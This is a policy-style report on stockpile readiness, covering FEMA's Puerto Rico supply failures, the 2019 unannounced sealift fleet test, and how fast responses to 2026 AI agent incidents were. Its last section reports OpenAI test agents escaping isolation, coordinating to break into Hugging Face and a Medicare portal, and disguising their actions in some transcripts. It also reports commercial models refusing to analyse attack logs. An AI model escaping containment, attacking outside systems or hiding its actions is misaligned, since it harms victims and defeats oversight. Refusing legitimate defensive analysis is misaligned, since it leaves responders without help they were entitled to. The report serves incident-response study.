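By July 2018 FEMA said it had raised the island's stock to 35 times as much water, 43 times as many tarpaulins and 16 times as many meals as at the start of the 2017 season. If the stock then was the same as just before Irma, the new stock was about 25 million litres of water, 570,000 tarpaulins and 4 million meals. The water would meet the drinking needs of everyone on the island for a little over two days. At the auditors' prices, the whole stock would cost about $57 million to buy. If the tarpaulins last ten years and the food and water three, holding the stock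 would cost about $16 million a year before rent. By the end of 2018 FEMA had spent about $2.5 billion on the response to Maria.

### When a second emergency comes before the first is over

Maria was the third major hurricane to hit the United States in less than four weeks. Harvey had flooded the Houston area in late August, and Irma had then struck the Caribbean and Florida. The earlier storms had depleted goods and tied up suppliers and staff.

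Just before Hurricane Harvey, FEMA had 59 advance contracts in place, 15 of them for goods. Harvey and Irma exhausted the contracts for meals, tarpaulins and water. The companies that made proper meals were already at capacity, so FEMA sent Puerto Rico boxes of snacks such as Oreos and cereal bars. Puerto Rican officials counted about 12 of these boxes as one meal. The two governments took about four months to agree on how to count them.

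FEMA then had to find new suppliers quickly. Between late August and the end of November, it committed more than $3 billion in 1,464 contract actions for the three hurricanes, compared with an average of about $1.3 billion a year for all purposes over the three fiscal years before 2017. It used its powers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of those of a company's other customers, for 515 contracts and orders. It had used those powers once after Hurricane Katrina and once after Hurricane Sandy.

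Some of the new suppliers failed. FEMA gave a company called Bronze Star two contracts for tarpaulins and plastic sheeting, and cancelled both within a month because nothing arrived. FEMA says it cancelled only three contracts in all and that the cancellations did not hinder its mission. Sklar (2021), testifying for the inspector general's office, said Bronze Star's failure delayed crucial supplies and kept residents from protecting their homes. Sklar's account of the effect on people without roofs is more convincing.

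FEMA was also short of staff, because a shared national pool is weakest when several regions need it at the same time. By the time Hurricane Maria landed, the agency had already committed 81 percent of the people trained on its tracking system to Texas or Florida.

A simple model gives an idea of the risk. Suppose serious disasters strike at random, once every *m* days on average, and the owner needs *R* days to restock. The chance that another one arrives first is

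1 − e^(−*R*/*m*)

In a hypothetical season when dangerous storms arrive at random, on average once every 60 days, a reserve that takes 14 days to refill has a 21 percent chance of facing another storm before it is full. If refilling takes 45 days, the chance is 53 percent. Real hurricanes tend to come in clusters, so these percentages probably understate the danger. The example suggests that an owner can prepare for a second event by restocking faster as well as by storing more.

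### Sixty-nine days

The inspector general's auditors traced shipments of meals, water, blankets, cots, tarpaulins and sheeting from September 2017 to April 2018. For those that reached the Puerto Rican government's sites, the time divided as follows:

| Part of the journey | Average time |
|---|---|
| Mainland to Puerto Rico | 13 days |
| In FEMA's custody on the island | 48 days |
| From FEMA's custody to the territory's sites | 7.5 days |
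| Total | about 69 days |

The goods sat on the island for about 70 percent of the time. Only 37 percent of the water and 45 percent of the meals that FEMA shipped in those months reached the territory's distribution sites.

The average may exaggerate the suffering, because it covers almost eight months and some of the later containers may have waited because nobody needed them yet. The auditors' survey of Puerto Rico's 78 municipalities gives a better idea of the first days. The first food and water took an average of ten days to arrive. Of 30 municipalities, only 8 received enough water in that first delivery, only 6 received enough food, and 12 had significant problems with expired food. The survey is also imperfect, since fewer than half of the municipalities replied and it took place a year after the storm.

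### Lost from view

The auditors found that FEMA had lost track of 4,462 shipments, about 38 percent of the total, with contents worth an estimated $257 million. Nearly all carried meals and water. In January 2018 staff changed the final location of 2,402 shipments in the tracking system to "unknown" staging areas.

FEMA had satellite trackers for its containers, but some did not work, staff failed to enter the numbers of others, and stacking containers on barges blocked the signal. The system recorded satellite data for only 3.4 percent of shipments within Puerto Rico. The shipping contractor, Crowley, also broke the seals on containers in Florida and repacked them to save space, then labelled the contents "relief supplies". Staff on the island had to open containers to see what was inside. About 1,000 containers may never have left the port in Florida.

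FEMA disputes the auditors' conclusion. After searching the island for months, it accounted for all but 19 of 9,775 containers, and valued the missing contents at $303,000. The auditors replied that finding a container does not mean finding the goods, since some were empty or held something else. Both claims can be true, but water found after several months is no use to people who needed it in the first week, and FEMA could not send goods where they were needed without knowing where the goods were.

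The tracking problems came partly from the contract. FEMA had signed it with Crowley in August 2016 to place goods in the Virgin Islands, with a limit of $4 million. It did not adequately cover transport to the port, handling at either end or trucking on the islands. After the storms, FEMA told Crowley orally to do all of this. Crowley billed about $159 million, roughly 40 times the limit. FEMA accepted $114 million as fair, and the rest went to litigation. FEMA did not require Crowley to return proof of delivery for goods it carried from the ports. When the auditors checked a sample of 90 shipments, FEMA could produce no supporting documents for 86.

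FEMA has since replaced this contract with one that covers the whole journey from the mainland to the islands.

### The last stretch

FEMA's plans for 2017 covered supplies only until their handover to the state or territory. That was enough in Texas, because the Texas National Guard distributed the goods and FEMA could see the stock at each site in the state's software. Puerto Rico could not do the same because its electricity had failed, 95 percent of its mobile phone masts were out of service and debris blocked many roads. Most local truck drivers were disaster survivors, so FEMA could not hire enough of them.

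FEMA took on much of the distribution. It leased trucks with drivers, sent food directly to some municipalities and worked with the military to drop supplies to isolated communities from the third day. Deciding what to send was also slow. Staff wrote more than 2,000 requests by hand, then had to review, sign and scan them before typing them into the computer system. A week after the storm, FEMA and its partners still did not know the condition of 37 of the island's 69 hospitals.

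A 2011 exercise had already found that Puerto Rico would need extensive federal help to move goods from the mainland and on to distribution points. Existing plans did not place any supplies in the municipalities before a storm, and 90 percent of the municipalities surveyed had received none. If each town had stored a few days of water, that supply would not have depended on the port or the roads, but the stock would have had to be guarded, rotated and replaced in 78 places.

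### Storms for which the supplies were in place

The best comparison comes from the same season. FEMA placed goods in Texas, Florida and neighbouring states before Harvey and Irma arrived, and moved large volumes into both states almost immediately afterwards. Almost all main roads reopened within a few days, so trucks could refill the staging areas from Fort Worth and Atlanta. The tracking system worked well because goods stayed on trucks all the way. (The Florida Keys had to wait, because Irma travelled up the state and prevented FEMA from moving supplies south straight away.)

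Shops in Florida also reopened after Hurricane Irma. More than six million customers lost power, but only 75,000 were still without it ten days after landfall. A reserve has to last only a few days when ordinary supply chains recover that fast. In Puerto Rico it had to last for months, and FEMA shipped 53 million meals.

On 9 October 2026, as Hurricane Isaias approached the northern Gulf Coast, FEMA sent management teams to Florida and Alabama and positioned rescue teams in the region, according to WFLA Orlando's *FEMA Prepares for Hurricane Isaias as Evacuations Expand Along Gulf Coast* (2026). It also had food, water and generators ready. That night, FEMA announced that President Trump had approved an emergency declaration for 27 Florida counties, under which the federal government pays 75 percent of the cost of emergency protection, according to Diario Las Américas' *Trump aprueba ayuda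 federal para 27 condados de Florida* (2026).

By 12 October, nine distribution points in four Florida counties were offering water and food, and crews had repaired more than 70 percent of the power cuts, according to La Nación's *Es oficial* (2026). WFTV's *Florida to receive $109 million from FEMA for Hurricane Isaias recovery efforts* (2026) reported that FEMA later awarded Florida's emergency agency more than $77 million for its response, including distributing supplies. The state therefore ran the final stage of distribution, and the federal government paid for most of it.

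Isaias is weaker evidence than the 2017 storms because nobody has audited the deliveries. FEMA announced no quantities, and WFLA Orlando described the supplies as waiting at distribution centres "around the country", which is where FEMA normally keeps them. Power was mostly back within three days, so the storm did not test how long the stock would last.

The quantities sent for the winter storm of January 2026 are known, but the supplies may have moved after the storm rather than before it. FEMA announced just after the storm that it would send 485,000 meals, 770,000 litres of water and 90 generators to staging sites in seven states. It also included 71 trucks with drivers, which it had lacked in Puerto Rico. Trucks bound for Mississippi were at the Atlanta centre on 26 January, according to Cook (2026), in *Commodities Ready to be Transported to Mississippi Following Severe Winter Weather*.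 Mississippi later distributed more than 100,000 meals.

### A smaller agency

In May 2026, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that FEMA had lost more than 5,000 employees since January 2025 and that nearly half of its 38 top posts were vacant (CBS News, *Top FEMA official Bob Fenton says "we're ready for hurricane season"*, 2026). GAO found that only 12 percent of the FEMA staff who manage disasters were available at the start of the 2025 hurricane season.

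Bob Fenton, then FEMA's acting head, told CBS News that the share of staff ready to deploy had recovered to a little over 30 percent, at the low end of the normal range. In June, FEMA (2026) reported that more than 5,700 of nearly 20,000 staff were ready to deploy at once, the second-highest number in five years. The number was high partly because fewer than 3,700 people were already in the field, compared with more than 6,100 a year earlier. This is real spare capacity, but the count does not show how many of these people can run the tracking system or manage a port.

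A funding shortage may be the bigger risk to the stock. In April 2026 FEMA's disaster fund fell below $3 billion, and the agency limited its spending to urgent needs. If a similar limit delayed restocking water and meals after one storm, the warehouse would be more likely to be empty when the next one hit.

States have a harder time planning their part. Brown (2026), in *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, reports that FEMA is rebuilding after a year of upheaval but that states are unsure what support they can count on. A state that expects less federal help has a reason to buy its own supplies, but if many states did so, they would lose the savings of a shared pool.

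### What a dollar spent early saves

FEMA can place goods in Florida before a hurricane because forecasters usually know days ahead roughly where it will land. Aid agencies working across the world often have no such forecast, especially for earthquakes, so they have to guess where supplies will be needed. Giving network defenders early access to a powerful AI model involves a similar guess about who will need it. The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food agency, runs depots in places such as Dubai, Panama City and Brindisi in Italy. Aid agencies store tents, blankets and other equipment there and aim to send them within a day or two of a request. The depots are close to airports, which shortens the first part of the journey but does little to speed up local delivery.

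In 2015 the UN children's agency UNICEF and the World Food Programme published a joint study of 49 investments in emergency preparation in Chad, Madagascar and Pakistan, such as stocks placed in advance and staff training. The investments cost $5.6 million in total. The agencies estimated that they would save about $12 million in later emergencies, or a little over $2 for each dollar spent, and speed up the response by more than a week on average.

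The basic calculation is

return = (cost of response without preparation − cost with preparation) / cost of preparation

Much of the saving is easy to understand. An agency that buys a tent early can compare prices and send it by sea, while one that buys it after an earthquake pays for a flight. But each disaster gets either a prepared or an unprepared response, so the agencies had to model the one that didn't happen, and they were evaluating their own spending. They also chose high-risk countries, where preparation is most likely to pay off.

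The result also depends on how often emergencies happen. If the $12 million assumes that they do occur, the spending pays for itself only when the chance of needing what it buys is at least 47 percent. That works out to about 19 percent a year for a stock that expires after three years, and about 6 percent a year for something that lasts ten years, such as a warehouse. These figures count only the agencies' money and leave out the value of reaching people sooner, which can justify preparation even where it loses money.

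The estimate of days saved has a different weakness. An agency can calculate how much sooner a shipment would reach a country, but people benefit only if somebody can carry it the rest of the way. In Puerto Rico, goods already on the island would have avoided the 13-day journey from the mainland but, unless something else had changed, would still have faced the other 55 days.

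## Testing readiness without notice: the Ready Reserve Force

The US military looks for weaknesses in its reserve of cargo ships before an emergency by ordering some of the ships to sea without warning, whereas Puerto Ricans discovered the weaknesses in FEMA's plans after the hurricane had hit. The military usually calls only a few ships, but in September 2019 it called 33 in less than a week and published the result.

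### The ships

The Ready Reserve Force, which dates from 1976, is a fleet of government-owned cargo ships that would carry the Army's and Marine Corps' vehicles and supplies to a war. The Maritime Administration, an agency of the Department of Transportation, owns the ships, private companies look after them under contract, and the Department of Defense pays. In June 2025 the fleet had 48 ships with an average age of more than 40 years, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Navy Efforts to Recapitalize Surge Sealift Vessels* (2025). The most useful are roll-on/roll-off ships, which tanks and trucks can drive onto over a ramp.

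In 2019, Military Sealift Command, the Navy's transport arm, kept another 15 ships for the same purpose, for a total of 61. Together with commercial ships, this fleet would move about 90 percent of the combat units' equipment.

The Maritime Administration sorts its ships by how many days they should need to get ready. A ship in class ROS-5 (ROS stands for reduced operating status) has a crew of about ten who maintain it, needs no shipyard work before it sails, and should be ready five days after the order. The Maritime Administration (2021) listed all 27 of the fleet's roll-on/roll-off ships in this class. Other ships get ten days. A ready ship still has to sail to a port and load, so the first delivery overseas comes much later.

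From 2016 to 2018 the Maritime Administration spent about $159 million a year maintaining and repairing 35 of its ships, or $4.6 million a ship, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of Surge Sealift Readiness Reporting* (2020). The Navy's 15 ships cost about $8.8 million each, including their crews. The U.S. Department of Transportation has since awarded ten-year contracts for 51 ships, worth $6.2 billion, or about $12 million a ship each year. Those contracts also cover sailing the ships in an emergency, so the cost of keeping them ready is lower.

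### The test of September 2019

On 16 September 2019, US Transportation Command ordered 28 ships to get ready for sea within five days. It called three more on 18 September and two on 21 September. These exercises have taken place without notice since 1994, and this was the fourth that year, according to DVIDS. Most involve three to five ships, according to The War Zone's *Pentagon Orders Sudden Deployment Drill Of Unprecedented Size For Its Sealift Ships*.

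The planners could not choose from the whole fleet because 22 of the 61 ships were out of action. Ten were in planned maintenance and 12 had already broken down, according to The Maritime Executive's *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (2019). Six months earlier, officials had told Congress that 13 ships were out of action.

Of the 33 ships called, 27 were ready on time and 32 eventually sailed. *Turbo Activation* (Mercogliano, 2019) explains what went wrong with the other six. A tropical storm delayed two ships in Texas. The *Regulus* was too tall to pass under a bridge and never left. A cabin fire on the *Capella* led to an extra Coast Guard inspection. A faulty data recorder delayed another ship by two days, and a valve problem delayed the last by a few hours.

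More problems appeared at sea. Three ships could not communicate securely at all. On three others, the equipment that makes fresh water failed, and the crews could not repair it at sea. Four of the fleet's newest and largest roll-on/roll-off ships took part, and none reached the 24 knots expected of them. One could manage only 16.4 knots because its engine ran too hot. At that speed, a voyage of 6,000 nautical miles would take 15 days instead of 10, a delay as long as the time allowed for getting the ship ready.

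Transportation Command's report of 16 December combined these results into a single figure, the "cumulative fleet success rate":

success rate = share of the fleet fit to be called × share of called ships ready on time × share of those without a serious fault

| Measure | Ships | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to be called | 39 of 61 | 63.9% |
| Ready for sea within five days | 27 of 33 | 81.8% |
| No fault that would delay a mission | 21 of 27 | 77.8% |
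| All three multiplied | | 40.7% |

The readiness target was 85 percent. Defense News' *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* reported that 40.7 percent of the 61 ships were fully ready, but that figure is an estimate. It assumes that the six fit ships the planners did not call would have done as well as the others. Only 21 ships, or 34 percent, passed every step.

Leaving out the three ships affected by the storm and the bridge raises the rate to about 45 percent, still little more than half the target. Excluding them is arguably fair because neither problem was a failure of the ships, but a real war could also start during a storm. The target was out of reach that week because ten ships were in planned maintenance. At most 51 of the 61, or 84 percent, could have sailed even if nothing had broken.

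The first public accounts were much more positive. Soon after the exercise began, the shipping news site gCaptain reported that 23 of the first 28 ships, or 82 percent, had got under way on time. In early October, an account from George Washington University described the fleet as doing "pretty well". The 82 percent figure was accurate, but it left out ships that were too broken to call up and faults that appeared at sea. When Transportation Command included those, the readiness rate fell by half.

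At a standing cost of $4.6 million a ship and a success rate of 41 percent, the government was paying about $11 million a year for each ship it could count on. At the target rate, it would have paid a little over $5 million.

### Real call-ups before and after

The fleet's largest real use was in the Gulf War, when the government activated 79 ships between 1990 and 1992, according to the Maritime Administration's *Ready Reserve Force (RRF)*. Many of them were late. Since 1990 the fleet has averaged about 27 activations a year, including exercises, and some of its ships sailed during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, as MarineLink reported. In 2019 most of the ships the military called were on time, so activation had probably improved since 1990. The large losses of capacity came from ships that were already unavailable before the order and from problems after departure.

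The 2019 exercise was the biggest activation since the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the military does not appear to have published results from another on that scale. The 2025 evaluation concluded that the fleet lacked the cargo capacity it needed for a war, but the evaluation's readiness projections are in a classified appendix. Reed's statement to the Senate in March 2026 described ships bought and retired but did not give a tested readiness rate.

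### Why the reports were too optimistic

Five weeks after Transportation Command published its results, the Inspector General released the audit of readiness reports from the 2017 and 2018 fiscal years. Military Sealift Command had relied on its contractors to report the condition of their own ships, because it thought the captains were best placed to judge. Nobody checked whether the faults that inspectors found also appeared in the captains' reports. The Maritime Administration's contractors used looser definitions. One of their ships was listed as available for 99 days with a fault that would have made it unavailable under the Navy's rules.

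Officials made things worse by including every ship listed as "available with limitations" in the fleet's total cargo space, apparently at its full capacity. The Maritime Administration's *RRF Characteristics Pamphlet* gave the fleet's reliability standard as "100% on-time activation of mission-ready ships", followed by 180 days without a major breakdown. Because the first half of that standard counts only mission-ready ships, a fleet with 60 of its 61 ships out of action would score 100 percent if the last one sailed on time.

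Mercogliano (2020), in *America's Surge Sealift*, blames the contracts. Operators' pay depends on whether a ship is fully operational, in reduced status or unavailable, so a company that reports a serious fault may lose money. Fixed-price contracts also reward companies for putting off repairs. His explanation is plausible, but neither he nor the auditors seem to have tested it. He criticises the auditors for not interviewing the companies, and they spoke to only three captains.

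Part of the gap would remain even if every crew were honest and careful, because a crew of ten on a moored ship has little chance to find out how the engine behaves after hours at full speed. On one of the large ships, the bolts holding a turbocharger broke under way. A captain could have reported that ship as ready in good faith. Better audits would catch faults that somebody already knows about, but finding the others requires running the ship.

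Old age causes both kinds of fault. Some parts are no longer sold, and some of the original manufacturers no longer service their equipment. Sixteen of the ships activated in 2019 ran on steam, which commercial shipping has almost abandoned, so few engineers keep the certificates needed to run them. The military found enough steam engineers for the exercise, but Mark Buzby, then head of the Maritime Administration, told Defense News that finding them was difficult and would get harder.

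Buzby was also worried about crews in general. The 33 ships had 333 mariners aboard when the order came and needed another 683. They found them without much trouble, but the unions had advertised the jobs as ten-day voyages, which a mariner could fit in between other work. The Maritime Administration estimated that the country had 11,768 qualified mariners and needed 11,678 to run the reserve and commercial fleets together, leaving 90 to spare if every one of them volunteered. In a long war, crews would want to go home after four to six months, and the agency thought it would then be about 1,800 people short. A ten-day exercise could not test that. Buzby's successor, Ann Phillips, later told a House subcommittee she was "not confident" of finding crews for every ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. May Not Have Enough Mariners Available to Mobilize Sealift Fleet*.

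### What changed afterwards

The Navy had planned since 2018 to extend the working lives of 31 ships from 50 to 60 years, buy an estimated 26 used ships and build new ones. By February 2025 it had extended the lives of six, bought seven and built none.

Officials decided that extending ships' lives cost more and more without making them much readier, and in April 2020 they cut the number of ships due for extension from 31 to eight. The Navy also dropped its design for a new class of ship because it was too expensive. It wanted to buy more used ships, but American shipyards rarely build roll-on/roll-off ships, and Congress allowed it to buy only ten foreign-built ones. Congress turned down five requests to lift that limit between 2018 and 2025.

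The fleet has nevertheless changed a good deal since then. Fourteen ships retired over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, including all eight ships of the fast class to which the *Regulus* and the *Capella* belonged. Former Army ships that had stored equipment overseas replaced them and added nearly 2 million square feet of cargo space. In March 2026 Reed reported the purchase of seven of the 12 used ships that Congress now allows. Three had finished their refits and were carrying out missions, and he expected the other four to be in service within the year. The 2025 evaluation had counted five as ready for a surge, so the two counts may use different definitions, the same problem as in 2019. Eleven more ships will retire between 2027 and 2031. The Maritime Administration received the requirements for a new design only in December 2025.

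The reporting may have improved less. The Inspector General considered four of the six recommendations in its 2020 audit unresolved when the audit was published. In 2025 the Navy also rejected a recommendation to review its replacement plan every year, saying that a joint board already did this. The evaluators asked for documents showing these reviews and received none.

### A procedure for testing a reserve

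The 2019 exercise got much right, including giving no notice and publishing the result. With some changes, the same steps would work for testing reserves of oil, shells or emergency water.

1. Define success before the test, and measure it against everything in the reserve. Anything under repair counts as unavailable, even if the repair was planned.
2. Choose what to test at random from the full list. The planners in 2019 picked from ships that their operators had reported fit, which made sense only because the report later counted the rest. An owner who chooses the sample by hand will tend to choose the best.
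3. Give no notice to anyone who would have to respond, including the contractors. To test the decision as well, start the clock with a simulated warning instead of the order. The 2019 exercise began with the order, so it measured none of the decision time. (A tabletop exercise, like the one held in 2024 on computing power, can test decisions, but nobody has to deliver anything.)
4. Continue until somebody receives something usable. For a shell line, that means a batch that passes its acceptance tests. For emergency water, it means bottles in a town rather than containers in a port. Transportation Command scored ships on getting under way and performing at sea, and did not score whether an army unit's tanks reached a foreign port.
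5. Publish the result with each rate shown separately. An enemy may learn something from it, so the owner could name the rates and keep back which ships failed. A secret result puts little pressure on anyone to pay for repairs.
6. Set aside money for repairs before the test. In 2019 the military already knew that 12 ships were broken, and according to Mercogliano the funds for repairs had reportedly been cut back that April. Another exercise would have found the same ships still broken.

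When a real emergency acts as an unplanned stress test, as the 2022 oil release did, the owner can still follow the last two steps.

### What a test costs, and the case for small ones

At assumed prices of $1,000 a day for each extra mariner and $50,000 a day for each ship's fuel, the 2019 exercise would have cost about $13 million, counting ten days of extra crew and four days of fuel. Upkeep for 50 of the ships costs roughly $290 million a year by the auditors' figures, so the exercise would have cost less than 5 percent of that, before repairs.

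Tests also wear out old machinery and can break it. A ship whose engine fails in an exercise is unavailable until it is repaired, which may take months if the parts are no longer made. Activating the whole fleet at once would therefore be a bad idea, since a war might begin while the damaged ships were in the yard. It would also take mariners away from commercial ships.

Small tests limit the cost and the damage, but a single one gives little information. Of the 33 ships called in 2019, 21 passed, or 64 percent. If every ship has that chance of passing, all four ships in a four-ship test would pass about one time in six. Four such tests in a year are much more informative. At 64 percent, about ten of the 16 ships would pass, while a fleet with a true pass rate of 85 percent would have ten or fewer passes only about once in 40 years. At the same assumed prices, the four tests would cost about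 $6.5 million, and the repair yards would receive the broken ships a few at a time.

Small tests miss problems that appear only when many ships need the same thing at once. Four ships need about 80 extra mariners, while all 61 would need more than 1,200, along with tugs, inspectors and berths. Transportation Command gave this as one reason for making the 2019 exercise so large. A sensible plan would be to run small tests at random every few months and a large one every few years to strain the shared supply of crews. Even the large test would have to last four to six months to reach the shortage Buzby expected, and no exercise is likely to run that long.

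## How fast an AI emergency response would have to be

No government has tested an AI emergency response without notice, the way the US military tested its cargo ships, but real incidents in 2026 show how long the steps take. Two clocks limit the time available. The incident clock runs from the first sign that an AI system is doing harm, or soon will, until people have contained it. The capability clock runs from when a leading company's model gains a dangerous ability until anyone can download a model with the same ability.

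### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. It meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other, but they escaped, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate study of the agents' behaviour the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

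Three weeks before the break-in, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got past the access limits on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the news took a long time to reach anyone who could act on it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government later tabled in parliament.

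| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First warning inside OpenAI | 26 May | none reported |
| Event | 11 to 13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Victim detects it | week of 13 July | not before OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI detects it | 19 July | by 12 August |
| OpenAI links it to its own agents | 20 July | by 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
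| Authorities learn of it | by 16 July, from Hugging Face | 10 September, by email |
| Public learns of it | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |
| Fullest account | 26 August | 23 November |

OpenAI's account of its initial response to the July incident names companies that OpenAI contacted but does not mention notifying any government. Hugging Face had already told law enforcement, when it did not yet know whose agents had attacked it.

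These two cases may not be typical. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* mentions that Anthropic, a rival developer, also said in July that its models had left their test environments and infiltrated three outside organisations. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has found.

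### Where the time went in July

OpenAI had three early signs. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a forbidden internet connection and exchanging messages with other agents. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July another alert revealed that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI shut that service down, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

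The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, 46 days after the first sign and six days after the third. OpenAI's account of the three signs mentions no shortage of staff or computers. People looked into the alerts, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the messages between agents meant. The test probably made this harder, because an agent taking a hacking test sets off security alarms even when it behaves as intended.

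In July there was plenty of warning, but the tolerable delay, the time in which help can still prevent the harm, was very short. The agents controlled several of Hugging Face's server clusters within 13 hours of gaining a foothold there, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI staff. More than 50 agents found the main message board within a few hours of its first message, and three days later hundreds were attacking together. An official who needed a day to approve a response would have been too late to prevent most of the damage.

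OpenAI learned from Hugging Face, not from its own alarms, that it was responsible for an attack on the company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July another alert showed that agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attackers had used them.

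Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of an OpenAI server, but OpenAI doesn't say when. If Hugging Face already had the name on 17 July, the two companies could have made the connection three days earlier by comparing evidence, and OpenAI could have stopped the tests before the agents took over more of its systems.

The tests stopped within hours of the alert of 19 July, but full containment took ten days. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving this family of models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more copy. The oil release had a similar gap between its first delivery and its full rate.

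OpenAI has since set itself a much shorter limit. Automated monitors now check the agents' written reasoning and actions, with the goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers.

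In July, a response within an hour would have been fast enough if the monitors had worked. The agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that judgement with hindsight, and the outside investigators did not examine its planned fixes. Someone could test the claim by staging a fake escape without telling the staff on duty, much as Transportation Command called up its ships without warning.

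A rule that makes staff pause when in doubt will sometimes stop harmless work. Staff should pause when the chance *p* that the alarm is real satisfies

*p* > cost of a needless pause / (cost of a needless pause + cost of an incident)

If a needless pause costs $100,000 and a break-in costs $10 million, the person on call should pause whenever the chance of a break-in is above about 1 percent. These figures are invented, but someone who has to explain every lost day of testing will probably wait until the chance is much higher. A rule agreed in advance takes away some of that pressure.

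### Where the time went in Australia

In the Medicare case, 92 days passed between the event and the day the Prime Minister's office learned of it. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the incident, and for about the first month nobody was looking. After the Hugging Face attack, the company began searching billions of past training and test runs, and it had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. More computing power might have shortened the search, but neither OpenAI nor the Australian documents identify what limited the search's speed.

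OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. It wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account, and it has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

The government took the last nine days. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. A weekend followed. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber security, on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber coordinator heard on about 19 September. The email had offered a briefing, but Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

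A duty to send the first facts within a day, and an address monitored around the clock to receive them, could have saved nearly all of the last 38 days, whereas more experts or computers would have saved little. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calling the manner of the notice "unacceptable". The delay would have mattered much more if the agent had taken something valuable or stayed inside the system.

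### What responders lacked

Once OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it brought in the security company CrowdStrike and invited METR and Redwood to study the agents' behaviour. The outside researchers reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after it identified its agents as the attackers. They worked at its offices for six days over three visits and mostly lacked access to records.

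For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, in mid-August, they received a broader set of 1,196. They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems themselves, and they could not question the main model. OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use that model either.

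Some of the records were also unreliable, because the agents had disguised their actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. The researchers found only obvious small tests but could not rule out subtler ones. A response team therefore needs copies of the logs that the agents cannot reach.

The researchers used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models in six days, because nobody could have read the material by hand in that time. OpenAI let them use the models faster on the second and third visits, after they asked. At the same daily rate, a three-month investigation would use about $6 million in credits, a little more than the upkeep of one reserve cargo ship for a year.

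Finding a model to trust was harder. The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents. It made errors that they missed for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models refused because their safety filters mistook the attack records for an attack. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run), and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not say how long the refusals delayed the analysis, but it advises other companies to vet a model they can run themselves before they need it.

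OpenAI decided which dates the independent investigators' study covered and could remove non-public information from it. The study did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Within those limits, the researchers praised the company's openness, and they accepted no payment apart from the credits. But three people on short visits are a very small team for investigating 1,200 agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

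The investigators were at OpenAI by invitation, and neither their report nor OpenAI's mentions a law that gave them a right to be there. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was charging the company under the main American law against hacking. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. After the summer, OpenAI asked the state to also require monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing. California is suing under public nuisance and unfair competition law, but a lawsuit is a slow way to get information.

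Australia set up a taskforce to look for gaps in its laws on reporting, enforcement and cyber defence. It will also judge whether OpenAI broke any law, though government sources thought that unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

The table compares the main delays.

| Delay | Days | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
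| First sign at OpenAI to the break-in | 46 | a rule for pausing tests; perhaps outside experts to read the alerts |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's finding that it was responsible | 4 | a place to compare evidence |
| That finding to the researchers' agreement | 9 | an agreement signed in advance |
| Researchers' first visit to the fuller set of records | 17 | an agreed list of records to hand over |
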